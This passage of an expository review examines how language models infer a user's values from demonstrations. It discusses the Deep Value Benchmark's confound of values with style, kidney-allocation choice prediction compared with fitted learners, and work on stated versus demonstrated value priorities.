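score(y) = P(y | new case, all demonstrations) / average P(y | one demonstration's text, the other demonstrations),

and the label with the highest score becomes the answer. Across 27 datasets, this raised GPT-J's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from 0.48 to 0.60. When arbitrary numbers replaced the usual labels, so that the model had to learn what they meant from the demonstrations, the score rose from 0.40 to 0.49. The correction would not solve the user's problem, though, because it doesn't distinguish a model that has learned her principle from one that has learned to prefer formal wording.

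### Training a model to resist cues

These experiments all used models released between 2019 and 2023. Ambiguous demonstrations still caused problems for the much larger Qwen model that Tong and colleagues tested in 2026. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2026) asked in *In-Context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* whether training could produce a model that learns from examples without using misleading features. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify images instead of text.

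In their main task, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in 90% of the examples it saw, the background matched the bird. Ordinary training produced a model that ignored the examples. On its worst combination of bird and background, it did no better with 512 examples than with 2. Harutyunyan and colleagues made two changes:

- They scrambled the numbers that encoded the images, in a different way for each training sequence, so that the model couldn't memorize the task and had to consult the examples.
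- They had the model predict labels for images in which the background was no guide to the bird, so that relying on it led to errors.

The resulting model did well on the task, but its resistance to the background was limited. When Harutyunyan and colleagues strengthened the background signal, the model relied on it entirely, getting every bird on the usual background right and every bird on the unusual background wrong. When they had the model predict the background instead, its accuracy was only 54.4%. They think it had learned to ignore that particular background rather than to work out from the examples which features were misleading.

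Training on many varied artificial tasks, each with its own misleading features, produced a more general learner. It handled new categories of animals and the original bird task, but it too failed when the background signal was very strong. These models had about 80 million parameters and worked on images, so the numbers don't apply to language models, but the failure to transfer is still a reason for caution. If a model ignores formality in the user's haircut case, she can't assume that it would also ignore length or the sex of the person asking.

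### What this predicts for moral cases

Language models already have leanings on many moral questions. If these leanings work like the preference for sentiment, a few contrary verdicts will barely change the strong ones. When a leaning is weak, the user's verdicts should have more effect, but so should any cue that accompanies them. The subject of the examples could also influence the model, since three stories about hurt feelings might make it more protective of feelings whatever the verdicts were.

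It is harder to predict whether newer models will be more or less teachable. Jang and colleagues cite evidence that instruction training strengthens a model's reliance on prior associations, which should make an assistant's existing moral judgments harder to change with examples. They also cite evidence that larger models learn unfamiliar labels better, which should make these models easier to teach.

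The user could adapt Min and colleagues' experiment by replacing her verdicts with random ones and checking whether the model's answers to new cases change. She would need more than three demonstrations, because three random choices between two options would match her original verdicts one time in eight. If the answers stay the same across several random sets, the model is probably recognizing a moral question and answering it in its own way.

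For film reviews, this resistance to contrary labels is often useful, because a negative label on a positive review is probably a mistake. But if a user's verdict on a moral dilemma differs from the model's, the difference may be what she wants the model to learn.

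## The Deep Value Benchmark: values against style in a user's choices

Si and colleagues' design, in which two features fit the same labels, also works for values. In the Deep Value Benchmark, Ashkinaze and colleagues made one feature a value, such as honesty or fairness, and the other a matter of taste, such as how often an assistant sends updates. All nine models they tested followed the taste feature more often than the value. It is less clear whether following the value would have been correct, or whether the models could easily detect it in the text.

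### Building the choices

In each case, a user chooses between two AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks for someone. Each agent combines one value with one taste.

The values come from two sources. The philosopher W. D. Ross listed several basic duties in 1930, any of which can give way to another when they conflict. Ashkinaze and colleagues used six: beneficence, fidelity, justice, non-maleficence (not harming others), reparation (correcting past wrongs) and self-improvement. They left out gratitude because it was unclear what a grateful assistant should do. The other five values, security, conformity, tradition, universalism and benevolence, come from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The researchers left out Schwartz's personal values, such as pleasure and power, because they wanted values about how to treat others.

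They then rewrote each value as a sentence about an AI agent. Fidelity, for example, became "An Agent should be honest and truthful." Each choice pairs two values from the same source, so fidelity can conflict with justice but never with tradition.

Ashkinaze and colleagues call the tastes "shallow preferences". OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address, and the researchers removed duplicates, leaving 38 pairs. Human raters then screened the pairs after reading definitions based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. Preferring blue Skittles to red ones is a shallow preference, while wanting to be just is a deep value.

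Twenty-eight raters placed pairs of tastes and pairs of values on a scale from −2 (deep value) to +2 (shallow preference). The values averaged −0.98 and the tastes 0.34, so raters clearly distinguished the two but put many of the tastes near the middle. Another 13 raters judged how widely each taste would apply and whether people would be evenly split on it. The researchers then kept the 20 pairs of tastes that leaned shallow and had the best combined scores for breadth and neutrality.

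"Style" is shorthand for these tastes, which include more than tone. Some concern what an assistant does, such as whether it adapts to its user or how often it gives feedback.

The researchers set the choices in eight areas, including healthcare, finance and law, and took typical work activities for each from a US government database of occupations. For each area, they drew 50 combinations of two values and two styles, 400 in total. For every combination, a language model wrote 40 demonstrations and 40 test cases. In the demonstrations, the user always prefers the agent with value 1 and style 1 to the agent with value 2 and style 2. In the test cases, the agents have swapped styles.

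The demonstrations are therefore perfectly confounded, and every test case is a separating case. The researchers also randomized the order of the two options, so the rule "choose the option listed second" doesn't fit these demonstrations, although it did fit the three about honesty.

### A user choosing a legal assistant

In one published example, a user needs help with legal work. In four demonstrations, the user chooses an agent that avoids harm and gives frequent feedback over one that corrects past errors and gives feedback only when necessary. In the first demonstration, the chosen agent plans legal tasks to avoid pitfalls and regularly reports its progress, while the rejected agent looks for inaccuracies in past decisions and sends updates only as needed.

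The model then has to predict which of two agents the user will choose for drafting and reviewing messages. Option A tries not to harm the legal team or its cases, and interrupts only when it must. Option B finds and resolves errors, and frequently sends detailed feedback.

| | Agent that avoids harm | Agent that corrects errors |
|---|---|---|
| Four demonstrations | frequent feedback (chosen) | feedback only when necessary |
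| Test case | feedback only when necessary (Option A) | frequent feedback (Option B) |

If the model answers "Option A", Ashkinaze and colleagues count it as following the value. If it answers "Option B", they count it as following the style. The deep value generalization rate (DVGR) is

DVGR = test cases where the model chooses value 1 with style 2 / all test cases.

A model would score 1 if it always followed the value and 0 if it always followed the style. Guessing would score about 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance.

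The score doesn't separate following the style from guessing. Suppose a model follows the value in a share *v* of cases, guesses in a share *g*, and follows the style in the rest. Its DVGR is then *v* + *g*/2. A score of 0.30 could mean that the model follows the value 30% of the time and the style 70%, or that it never follows the value, follows the style 40% of the time, and guesses in the other 60%.

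### What the nine models chose

Each model received ten questions for each of the 400 combinations at each of three demonstration counts, for a total of 12,000. About 97% of the replies contained a usable answer, leaving 104,725 trials across the nine models. The overall DVGR was 0.30, and every model scored significantly below 0.50.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried two other prompts on a sample of 1,302 questions. With the chain-of-thought prompt, the model wrote a rationale of about 50 words before answering. The other prompt told the model to predict from the user's underlying values instead of shallow preferences, and to defer to the values if the two conflicted, but it didn't name the values.

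| Model | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
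| All models | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Larger models did not reliably do better. In five comparisons between smaller and larger models from the same family, the smaller model had the higher DVGR three times, and the average difference was 0.07. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to make models generalize values.

The small advantage of smaller models is hard to interpret, though, because guessing moves a score towards 0.5. Llama 3 8B scored 0.37, while the larger version scored 0.24. The smaller model may have followed the value more often, or it may have been worse at following any pattern. Testing the models on ordinary cases, without swapping the styles, would help to distinguish these explanations. A model that guessed often would make mistakes there too, while one that consistently followed either the value or the style would do well.

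The models chose the same option on 74% of questions on average. Two models that each scored 0.30 and answered independently would agree only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Something about particular questions therefore seems to lead models to the same answer. This could be how clearly the text conveys the value, or a shared tendency to choose Option A.

Chain of thought significantly lowered the DVGR in seven of the nine models. Ashkinaze and colleagues read some of the rationales and found that they often mentioned the styles, which they think may have given the styles more influence. The 50-word rationales were short, and none of the nine models was trained to reason at length before answering, so the result may not apply to models that are.

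### Why some values did better

The value the user preferred affected the DVGR more than the setting or the number of demonstrations did. The DVGR was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement. Across settings, it was highest in commerce, healthcare and finance, and lowest in communication, education and customer service.

The models could have scored 0.51 for tradition by guessing, or by leaning towards the more traditional option regardless of the demonstrations, so the score doesn't show that they learned this value half the time. Reversing the user's choices, as in the haircut test, would help to distinguish learning from a preference the models already had.

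Ashkinaze and colleagues tried to explain the differences by asking the models to rate each value from 1 to 10 for how common it is and how distinct it is from other values. The odds that the model followed a value were about 14% lower for each extra point of popularity and about 25% higher for each extra point of distinctiveness. Starting from a DVGR of 0.30, one extra point of popularity would bring it down to about 0.27, while one extra point of distinctiveness would bring it up to about 0.35.

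The result for popularity is surprising, because a learner that assigned common values a higher prior probability should be more likely to attribute the user's choices to them, not less. The result for distinctiveness is easier to understand, because distinct values may be easier to recognize in the text. For example, the benchmark defines tradition as respect for traditional culture and religion, which an option can hardly express without mentioning something recognizable, whereas an agent that avoids harm may look much like one that is careful, honest or good at its job. But the analysis is exploratory, and a correlation across eleven values could have other causes.

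### Which answer the demonstrations support

The demonstrations confound value with style, so which one a model follows in the test case must depend on a leaning it already had or on how it reads the text. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept much of this. They call the design a worst case, note that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that one could view the scores as measures of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer one rule over another when the data fit both.

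A score of 0.5 is therefore useful for comparison, but it isn't a pass mark. The DVGR depends on both what a model believes and how it chooses answers based on those beliefs. Suppose an ideal learner started out assigning a probability of 0.6 to the style being the better explanation and 0.4 to the value. Its DVGR would be 0 if it always gave the likelier answer, but 0.4 if it chose each answer with the probability it assigned to it.

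The user might also care about both, for example by wanting an agent that avoids harm and gives frequent updates. When the test case makes her give up one of them, her choice depends on how much each matters to her. The demonstrations don't show this because she never had to choose between them.

This also makes the benchmark different from the haircut case. If a model says the cousin should hear a lie because the lie is more formal, it has given a bad reason for a moral verdict. But a model that predicts a client will choose an assistant that keeps her informed may be right about her, because people often choose products for reasons they wouldn't call deep values. The raters agreed that most of the selected styles were shallow, but they didn't judge whether a shallow preference could decide which assistant someone picks.

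The leaning still has practical consequences. Ashkinaze and colleagues imagine a patient who repeatedly chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments. The doctors all happen to practice family medicine. An assistant that learned only that she chooses family doctors might steer her away from a specialist who explains things well. Her choices fit both rules, so asking her which one matters would be safer than guessing.

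### Why more demonstrations made no difference

The DVGR was 0.31 with the fewest demonstrations, 0.30 with 20 and 0.30 with 40. (The design description gives the smallest number as five, but the results and the legal example use four.) The value and the style were confounded in the additional demonstrations too, so even an ideal Bayesian learner's odds between them would stay the same. The flat result therefore doesn't show a failure to learn from additional evidence.

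A model that ignored the demonstrations would also produce a flat result. Ashkinaze and colleagues don't report a condition without demonstrations, so the scores don't show how much the first four changed the models' choices. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), models predicted individual human evaluators' judgments from examples of each person's earlier judgments. The models did significantly worse with one example than with four or eight, and about equally well with four and eight. If the Deep Value Benchmark is similar, most of the learning may happen before the fourth demonstration, where its measurements begin.

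Models' existing preferences among values probably don't explain the low average. Each value appears on the preferred side in some combinations and on the rejected side in others, so a fixed preference for, say, justice over fidelity should raise the DVGR about as often as it lowers it. Adjusting each model's score for differences between values changed it by only 0.003 on average.

A model's existing preferences between styles are harder to rule out. If frequent feedback were usually style 1 and a model already favored frequent feedback, it would choose the option with style 1 in the test cases without learning anything from the demonstrations. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that values occurred on both sides, but they don't explicitly say this about styles. Their published procedure appears to list each pair of styles in only one order, which would give 320,000 possible combinations and repetitions.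 They report a pool of more than 500,000, so they may have used both orders or counted the demonstrations and tests separately.

The styles were not perfectly neutral, either. Across all the candidate pairs, raters expected an even split in only 22.5% of their ratings, and in 38.6% they expected many more people to prefer one side. The selection favored the more neutral pairs, which should have reduced the problem. Reversing the user's choices would test this directly too.

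### What the explicit instruction adds

The objection that neither choice was correct is weaker when the prompt tells models to follow values, because a model that can tell values from styles no longer has to infer which should decide the case. With that instruction, the average DVGR rose only from 0.30 to 0.33. Six models improved significantly, by 0.03 to 0.06, and none reached 0.50.

There are several possible reasons. A model might understand the instruction but fail to work out which value the user preferred. It might recognize the value but still give more weight to the style. Or it might count the style as a value. The instruction doesn't define "underlying values", and someone who always chooses an agent that keeps her informed could well have an underlying commitment to transparency.

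Ashkinaze and colleagues favor the first explanation because models were right 95.3% of the time when told which value a user preferred and asked which option the user would choose. They infer that models struggle to work out the value from choices but can recognize it once they know what to look for. However, the options in those questions kept their original styles, so choosing the value never meant going against the style in demonstrations. A better comparison would name the value, keep the demonstrations, and swap the styles in the test case. A high score would suggest that models have trouble inferring the value, while a low score would suggest that style still strongly influences their answers.

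### How clearly the options show the value

The instructions for writing the options may have made the styles easier to spot than the values. They told the language model to display both clearly, but twice told it not to name the values, with no such ban for the styles. The ban prevents a model from simply matching the word "justice", but options in the same style could still repeat the same words.

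The other published legal example shows how this can happen. The researchers define an adaptive style as preferring agents that "adjust their behavior based on user interactions". In one option, the agent adjusts its approach "based on user interactions", which nearly repeats the definition. The same option expresses the value of not harming others less directly, as an attempt to minimize negative impacts on the people involved. This difference does not hold for both values, because the other option describes correcting past errors almost as directly as the definition of reparation does.

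In the example with four demonstrations, the style is even easier to follow. All four rejected options contain the word "only", as in "updates only when necessary", and none of the chosen options do. The test option that counts as following the value also contains "only", so a model could choose the other option by avoiding that word. The word "harm" is a clue in the other direction, but it appears in just two of the four chosen options, while the other two describe the value as avoiding risks or mistakes.

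The values themselves are hard to distinguish in this case. All four chosen options concern potential problems, such as pitfalls or legal issues, while the rejected options deal with existing inaccuracies and past oversights. But in the test case, the agent meant to correct past errors looks for "potential communication errors", and the agent meant to avoid harm does not mention potential problems. Preventing an error before anyone sends the message sounds more like avoiding harm than making up for a past mistake.

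Two of the demonstrations also connect frequent updates with preventing problems. One describes keeping the user informed at every step as a way to prevent issues, and the other describes transparency similarly. Someone who had correctly identified harm avoidance as the user's value could therefore still choose the option with frequent feedback in order to avoid harm. Ashkinaze and colleagues would count that choice as following the style.

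One example can't show how common this problem is among the 32,000 generated cases, but it means a low DVGR could partly reflect unclear test cases. One way to check is to have people rate how clearly each option expresses its value and its style, then measure the DVGR on cases where the two are equally clear.

Research on embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that can be compared for similarity, gives some indirect support to an explanation based on wording. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tested whether these models place an opinion closer to one that agrees with it in different words or one that disagrees in similar words. One model, sentence-T5-XL, placed the agreeing opinion closer 48.3% of the time, about as often as chance. Three others placed the disagreeing opinion closer in 70% to 95% of cases. A system that predicted choices by matching wording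 would tend to follow whichever feature was repeated in the most similar words. These results show that wording can hide a shared preference, but they don't show that it did so in the Deep Value Benchmark, whose nine models do more than compare embeddings.

*VIBE-Bench* (2026) found a related tendency in methods that adapt language models to individual users. These methods favored links between a person's profile and preferences that were close in meaning, and did worse when the link connected different concepts. The conclusion "She wants regular updates" stays close to the words of the demonstrations, but to conclude "She puts avoiding harm before correcting past errors", the model has to connect descriptions of pitfalls, legal risks and mistakes.

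### What the human checks covered

Ashkinaze and colleagues checked the generated choices in two ways, and the scores were high in both. Neither check measures how people would do on the benchmark.

In the first, 20 people completed 200 trials. In each trial, they saw the user's preferred value, the rejected value and a definition of each, then predicted which of two agents the user would choose. 91% of their answers matched the preferred value. This is good evidence that people can recognize the values in the options when told which ones to look for. It also shows that they find it plausible for a value to guide this kind of choice.

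In the second check, 21 people completed 210 trials. In each trial, they matched two options to descriptions of their value and style. They were right 98% of the time, but someone could get every answer right by looking only at the style. For example, if one description mentions frequent feedback and the other minimal feedback, a participant can match them without working out which agent avoids harm. The 98% is therefore little evidence of how clearly the options express values.

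Both checks used the original pairs, with value 1 still attached to style 1. No participant had to infer a value from a series of choices and then apply it after the styles were swapped. The third human study screened the candidate styles and involved no predictions about a user's choices.

A DVGR of 0.30 is hard to interpret without human scores on the same task. If people shown the four legal demonstrations chose Option A 90% of the time, the models would be missing something that people readily infer. If people also scored 0.30, the score would reflect the demonstrations and the wording more than a weakness peculiar to language models. People might also say they couldn't tell, an answer the models weren't offered.

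Language models also completed both checks, scoring 95.3% on the first and 98.7% on the second, slightly above the human participants. These scores make it unlikely that the models generally misunderstood the options, but they don't show how people and models would compare on the harder task.

### Results for newer models

The newest models in the benchmark are the three from the GPT-4.1 family, tested in versions from April 2025. The paper was revised in January 2026 but still covers nine models, and nobody appears to have published a DVGR for a model released in 2026. The scores therefore come from an older generation of models, and their lack of clear improvement with size is a poor basis for predicting how newer models would do.

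*PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a paper on personalization, tested whether models could infer preferences that users had revealed only indirectly in earlier conversations. Versions of GPT-5, which came out after all nine models in the Deep Value Benchmark, were only 40% to 55% accurate. The models also relied on what people in general tend to prefer, and did worse when a user's preferences went against a stereotype. This suggests that at least one newer generation of models still had difficulty inferring unstated preferences, but it doesn't show whether those models would choose a value over a style when both fitted the evidence.

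*APM* (2026) instead tests whether models can infer a user's style preferences, such as tone, length and formality. It assigns these preferences at random to users with different attributes, so a model has to find evidence of them in the user's conversations. It can't do well by assuming that certain kinds of people like certain styles, or by writing in a way most readers would approve of. A positive score therefore indicates that the model has inferred something about that user.

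The same principle would make a result about values easier to interpret. An experimenter could randomly assign each simulated user to follow either the value or the style, then include a few demonstrations in which the two favor different options. The user's choices in those cases would show which one the user follows, so there would be one correct answer. A model that always favored style would do well for half of the users and badly for the rest, while a model that learned from the choices would do well for all of them.

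## Learning one person's priorities from twenty kidney-allocation choices

In the Deep Value Benchmark, nobody can check whether the simulated user cared more about the value or the style. With real people, a prediction can be checked against what the person chose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) showed language models twenty of one person's decisions about which of two patients should get a kidney, then had them predict twenty more of that person's decisions. Most of the models did about as well without seeing the first twenty.

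### Forty choices per person

The decisions come from a survey in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020). Each participant judged 40 pairs of patients, with one kidney available for each pair. Each patient had a randomly generated age, level of alcohol consumption and number of dependents. One group of 132 people had to choose a patient every time. Another group of 132 saw the same pairs but could also choose to flip a coin. Dickerson and colleagues call these the strict and indecisive versions.

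The prompt first stated that the patient who did not get the kidney would probably die within a year. It then instructed the model to represent a user's values and listed twenty of that user's decisions. Each decision had one sentence per patient, giving the three attributes, followed by the user's choice. The model then had to choose between the patients in the other twenty pairs as the user would.

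For comparison, the researchers tested the models without demonstrations. They also fitted two simple learners, a decision tree and a small neural network, to each person's twenty decisions. The tree sorts cases using up to four yes-or-no questions about the attributes, and the network has two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. The table lists the language models by how much the demonstrations helped them in the strict version, with the largest gain first.

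| Percentage of decisions predicted correctly | Strict, no demonstrations | Strict, 20 demonstrations | Indecisive, no demonstrations | Indecisive, 20 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.47 | 64.24 | 47.23 | 54.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.20 | 57.95 | 44.45 | 47.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.29 | 57.47 | 45.87 | 48.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.93 | 60.98 | 46.63 | 47.36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.23 | 64.10 | 51.61 | 54.47 |
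| Gemma 3 27B | 53.51 | 51.01 | 40.62 | 42.83 |
| GPT-4o | 60.51 | 57.19 | 47.51 | 44.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.94 | 54.36 | 48.21 | 43.29 |
| Decision tree | – | 76.56 | – | 71.12 |
| Small neural network | – | 82.44 | – | 76.09 |

In the strict version, four models improved and four got worse, and the average went from 58.6% to 58.4%. Each score is based on 2,640 predictions (20 for each of 132 people), so random variation could shift it by a couple of points. The clearest changes are Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 5.8 points and DeepSeek-V3's loss of 5.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the newest of the eight and reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons at length, but it gained only one point.

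Scores are lower in the indecisive version partly because there are three possible answers. In a pilot study with the same attributes, McElfresh and colleagues found that people chose to flip a coin 30% of the time, and a model that never flipped would be wrong in those cases. Six of the eight models improved with demonstrations, but some of that gain could come from learning that this user sometimes flips a coin rather than learning how she weighs age against drinking.

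### How choices reveal a trade-off

The simplest way to recover someone's priorities is to assume that she gives each attribute a fixed weight and adds up the weighted differences between the patients. Suppose neither patient has dependents, and the respondent prefers younger patients and lighter drinkers. Let one extra drink a day count against a patient as much as *k* extra years of age.

- Patient A is 30 and has three drinks a day. Patient B is 40 and has one. She chooses A, so ten years outweigh two drinks. This means that 2*k* is less than 10, and *k* is below 5.
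- Patient A is 30 and has four drinks a day. Patient B is 36 and has one. She chooses B, so three drinks outweigh six years. This means that 3*k* is more than 6, and *k* is above 2.

Two choices show that *k* is between 2 and 5. Age outweighs drinking in one choice and drinking outweighs age in the other, so together they give both a lower and an upper limit, which the three verdicts for honesty did not.

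The range is enough to predict some new choices. If she has to choose between a 30-year-old who has two drinks a day and a 50-year-old who doesn't drink, the drinks count for between 4 and 10 years, which is less than the 20-year age gap, so she should choose the younger patient. If the non-drinker is 36, her choice depends on whether *k* is above or below 3. This would be a good question to ask her next, because either answer narrows the range.

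Real people are less consistent than this, so models of choice usually replace the firm limits with probabilities. A common version, which McElfresh and colleagues use as one of their baselines, is

P(she chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)),

D = *a* × (B's age − A's age) + *d* × (B's drinks − A's drinks) + *c* × (A's dependents − B's dependents).

The weights *a*, *d* and *c* measure how much each attribute matters, and *k* is *d* divided by *a*. Larger weights also make her choices more predictable. If *a* is 0.2, her first choice has a probability of 0.69 when *k* is 3 and 0.40 when *k* is 6. Choosing A therefore multiplies the odds that *k* is 3 rather than 6 by about 1.7, but doesn't rule out 6. Further choices multiply the odds again, just as the separating cases did for the honesty rule. Twenty choices can narrow the weights down considerably because there are only three to estimate.

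McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models built on weighted sums to twenty of each person's choices and tested them on the other twenty. Most people's weights had the same signs, favoring younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents. In the strict version, one of the best models allowed for hesitation when two patients scored about the same. It gave a typical probability of 0.64 to the choices it was fitted to and 0.63 to the new ones, so it predicted new choices almost as well.

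A neural network with the same two layers as Dickerson and colleagues' gave a typical probability of 0.97 to choices it had seen, but only 0.61 to new ones. It had largely memorized its examples and was overconfident about new cases. Dickerson and colleagues counted only whether the network picked the right answer, so overconfidence didn't lower its score.

### What the fitted learners had to work with

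If a simple learner can predict 82% of a person's choices from twenty examples, those examples must contain enough information to reach that accuracy, so a shortage of evidence can't explain the language models' low scores.

But the fitted learners had an easier task because they received only the relevant attributes, as numbers. The language models had to infer from sentences which details mattered and how. They could also draw on what they had learned about medical ethics, which might have led them to choose a different patient.

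This advantage is probably smaller here than in most moral cases, because the prompts mentioned little besides the three attributes and always in the same form. The options in an ordinary dilemma differ in many ways at once. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) represented each option in such dilemmas by 4,096 numbers, far too many to estimate a weight for each from a few choices. They then had a language model suggest ten meaningful dimensions, such as privacy. In an experiment with 450 people, a preference model restricted to these dimensions predicted new choices better than one restricted to random dimensions.

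The user with her honesty examples would face the same problem. Before she could fit a weighted sum, someone would have to score each case for how much the truth matters and how much it hurts. Choosing those two scores would already exclude formality and position as explanations. A good result from the fitted learner would then show that her verdicts reveal a trade-off between truth and comfort, but not that a learner could discover from the text that these were what mattered.

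### Predicting one person or everyone

Dickerson and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, but they measured something different. They trained four open-weight models on 30 decisions from each of the 132 people, 3,960 in all, and tested them on each person's remaining ten. The training examples described the patients and gave the decision but did not identify who had made it, so when two people would choose differently between the same patients, a model could not predict both choices correctly.

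The resulting scores measure population-level accuracy, which is how well one shared rule predicts everyone's choices. The table compares this with individual-level accuracy, which is how well a rule learned from one person predicts that person's choices.

| Learner | What it learned from | Strict | Indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | One person's 20 decisions | 82.4% | 76.1% |
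| Small neural network | 3,960 decisions by everyone | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | One person's 20 decisions | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| Decision tree | 3,960 decisions by everyone | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B, no fine-tuning | No decisions | 58.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen-3-14B, fine-tuned | 3,960 decisions by everyone | 76.7% | 65.8% |

Qwen-3-14B improved the most. The other three models rose from 54–57% to 69–74% in the strict version. The training set contains almost 200 times as many decisions as the few-shot prompt, although Dickerson and colleagues describe it as small, which it is for fine-tuning.

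A single rule for everyone therefore predicts about 77% of strict choices. A language model could reach that score by recognizing what most people prefer, without learning anything about the particular user. Even with demonstrations, the eight models averaged only 58%, so they missed much of the common pattern as well as the individual differences.

Learning from one person instead of everyone raised the network's score by about 6 points in the strict version and 10 in the indecisive one. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ, but it suggests that most of the network's 82% comes from preferences people share. Individual differences seem to matter more when people can flip a coin. This fits McElfresh and colleagues' findings that 26 of the 132 people who had that option never used it, and that different explanations of hesitation fitted different people.

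Fine-tuning also taught the models to flip coins, but usually in different cases from the person. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

Training could instead teach a model how to learn about a person. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes training language models to imitate an optimal Bayesian model, so that they update their predictions about each new user as that user makes more choices. Fine-tuning on everyone's kidney decisions doesn't directly teach this, because it doesn't give the model a sequence of decisions identified as one person's.

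### Why the demonstrations helped so little

Models might have kept their prior preferences, as some did in the language tasks. Some models clearly have strong preferences. In a separate experiment with patients who differed in age, drinking and health, both DeepSeek models consistently chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. Someone who decides only by age and someone who decides only by drinking would agree on about half of random pairs. So a model could favor younger patients and lighter drinkers, as people do, and still predict people's choices badly because it weights the attributes differently.

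Prior preferences can't fully explain the results, though. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 5.6 points, so the demonstrations must have changed some of its answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy was nearly the same both times (64.23% and 64.10%), but it may have either kept nearly all its answers or changed hundreds of them and gained about as many correct predictions as it lost. Dickerson and colleagues don't report how many answers changed, so we can't tell which happened.

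The models may also have used the choices but estimated the weights badly. Similar difficulties appear outside ethics. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on seven sets of choices about topics such as travel, cars and beer. In one condition, the model saw a person's past choices in the prompt and predicted the next ones directly. In the other, the model only gave advance estimates of the person's trade-offs, such as how much they would pay to save an hour, and a Bayesian learner revised these estimates after each choice.

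The direct predictions were never significantly more accurate than the Bayesian learner's and were up to 18 points less accurate. On four of the datasets, they fell further behind as the choices accumulated, while on the other three they improved about as fast. The model's estimates evidently contained useful information about typical trade-offs, because they made the learner more accurate before it had received any choices. The model was less reliable at revising its predictions for a particular person. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?*, found a more extreme case in Gemma 2, whose performance stayed constant as it received more information.

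We could test this explanation by giving the model the weights. The prompt could say that the user treats one extra drink a day as equivalent to three years of age, and give a similar rate for dependents. If accuracy then rose to around 80%, that would show that the model can apply a trade-off it failed to infer. *Beyond expert users* (2026) found a gap of this kind in newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They were good at finding products when given a user's full preferences, but did worse when they had to learn the preferences through conversation.

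An experimenter could also fit a weighted sum to the model's answers, with and without the demonstrations. If *k* stayed the same, the model would be keeping its prior preference. If *k* moved towards the respondent's value but stopped short, the model would be learning too little from the choices. If *k* moved in different directions for similar respondents, poor estimation would be a more likely explanation. A model that is learning slowly should also do better with twenty demonstrations than with five.

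The prompt may have caused some of the errors. McElfresh and colleagues describe the survey as giving drinks per week, but Dickerson and colleagues' sample prompt gives drinks per day. If they didn't convert the numbers, the models were judging patients who drank much more than the patients in the survey. This would not have affected the fitted learners, which received only numbers. But the sample prompt may be just an illustration, because its cases are simpler than the random ones in the survey.

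The models also normally saw their own earlier answers in the conversation. By the last test case, a model could have seen 19 of its own predictions along with the user's 20 decisions. If its first predictions followed its own preferences, seeing them might have made it more likely to keep following those preferences. In another of the paper's experiments, which used 14 fixed pairs, removing the earlier questions and answers changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preferred patient in four pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in none. Running each test case in a new conversation would remove this influence. Giving the attributes in a table with clear units would show whether describing them in sentences was a problem.

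An experimenter could check whether an improvement was specific to the user by giving the model one respondent's demonstrations and testing it on another's choices. None of the changes above would show this. If Gemini 2.5 Pro again rose from 58% to 64% with a stranger's decisions in the prompt, it would have learned something about how people in general allocate kidneys, but nothing that distinguished the person whose choices it was predicting from the other 131 respondents.

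## Stating a value priority, showing it, and asking the model to name it

A model may predict someone's choices badly because it failed to infer her priority from the examples, or because it inferred the priority but failed to apply it. Stating the priority in the prompt, like giving a model the weights for the kidney choices, would show whether the model can apply it without having to infer it. Ashkinaze and colleagues instructed models to follow underlying values, which raised the DVGR only to 0.33, but this instruction didn't test that ability because it never named the value the user preferred.

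### The same priority, stated and shown

*Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) compared stated and shown priorities in 20 language models. Its 1,730 dilemmas cover four conflicts that the writer Rushworth Kidder described in 1996: truth against loyalty, the individual against the community, the short term against the long term, and justice against mercy. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas, which come from 23 areas of life. In one, a woman discovers that her brother is cheating on his wife, and she can either urge him to confess or keep his secret.

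The researchers first asked each model what it would recommend. They then asked again with a prompt that favored the other value, and counted how often the model changed its choice. One version of the prompt stated the priority, for example that loyalty is more important than truth. The other gave one, five or ten examples from different areas of life in which someone always acted on the favored value. Both versions told the model to follow the priority when choosing.

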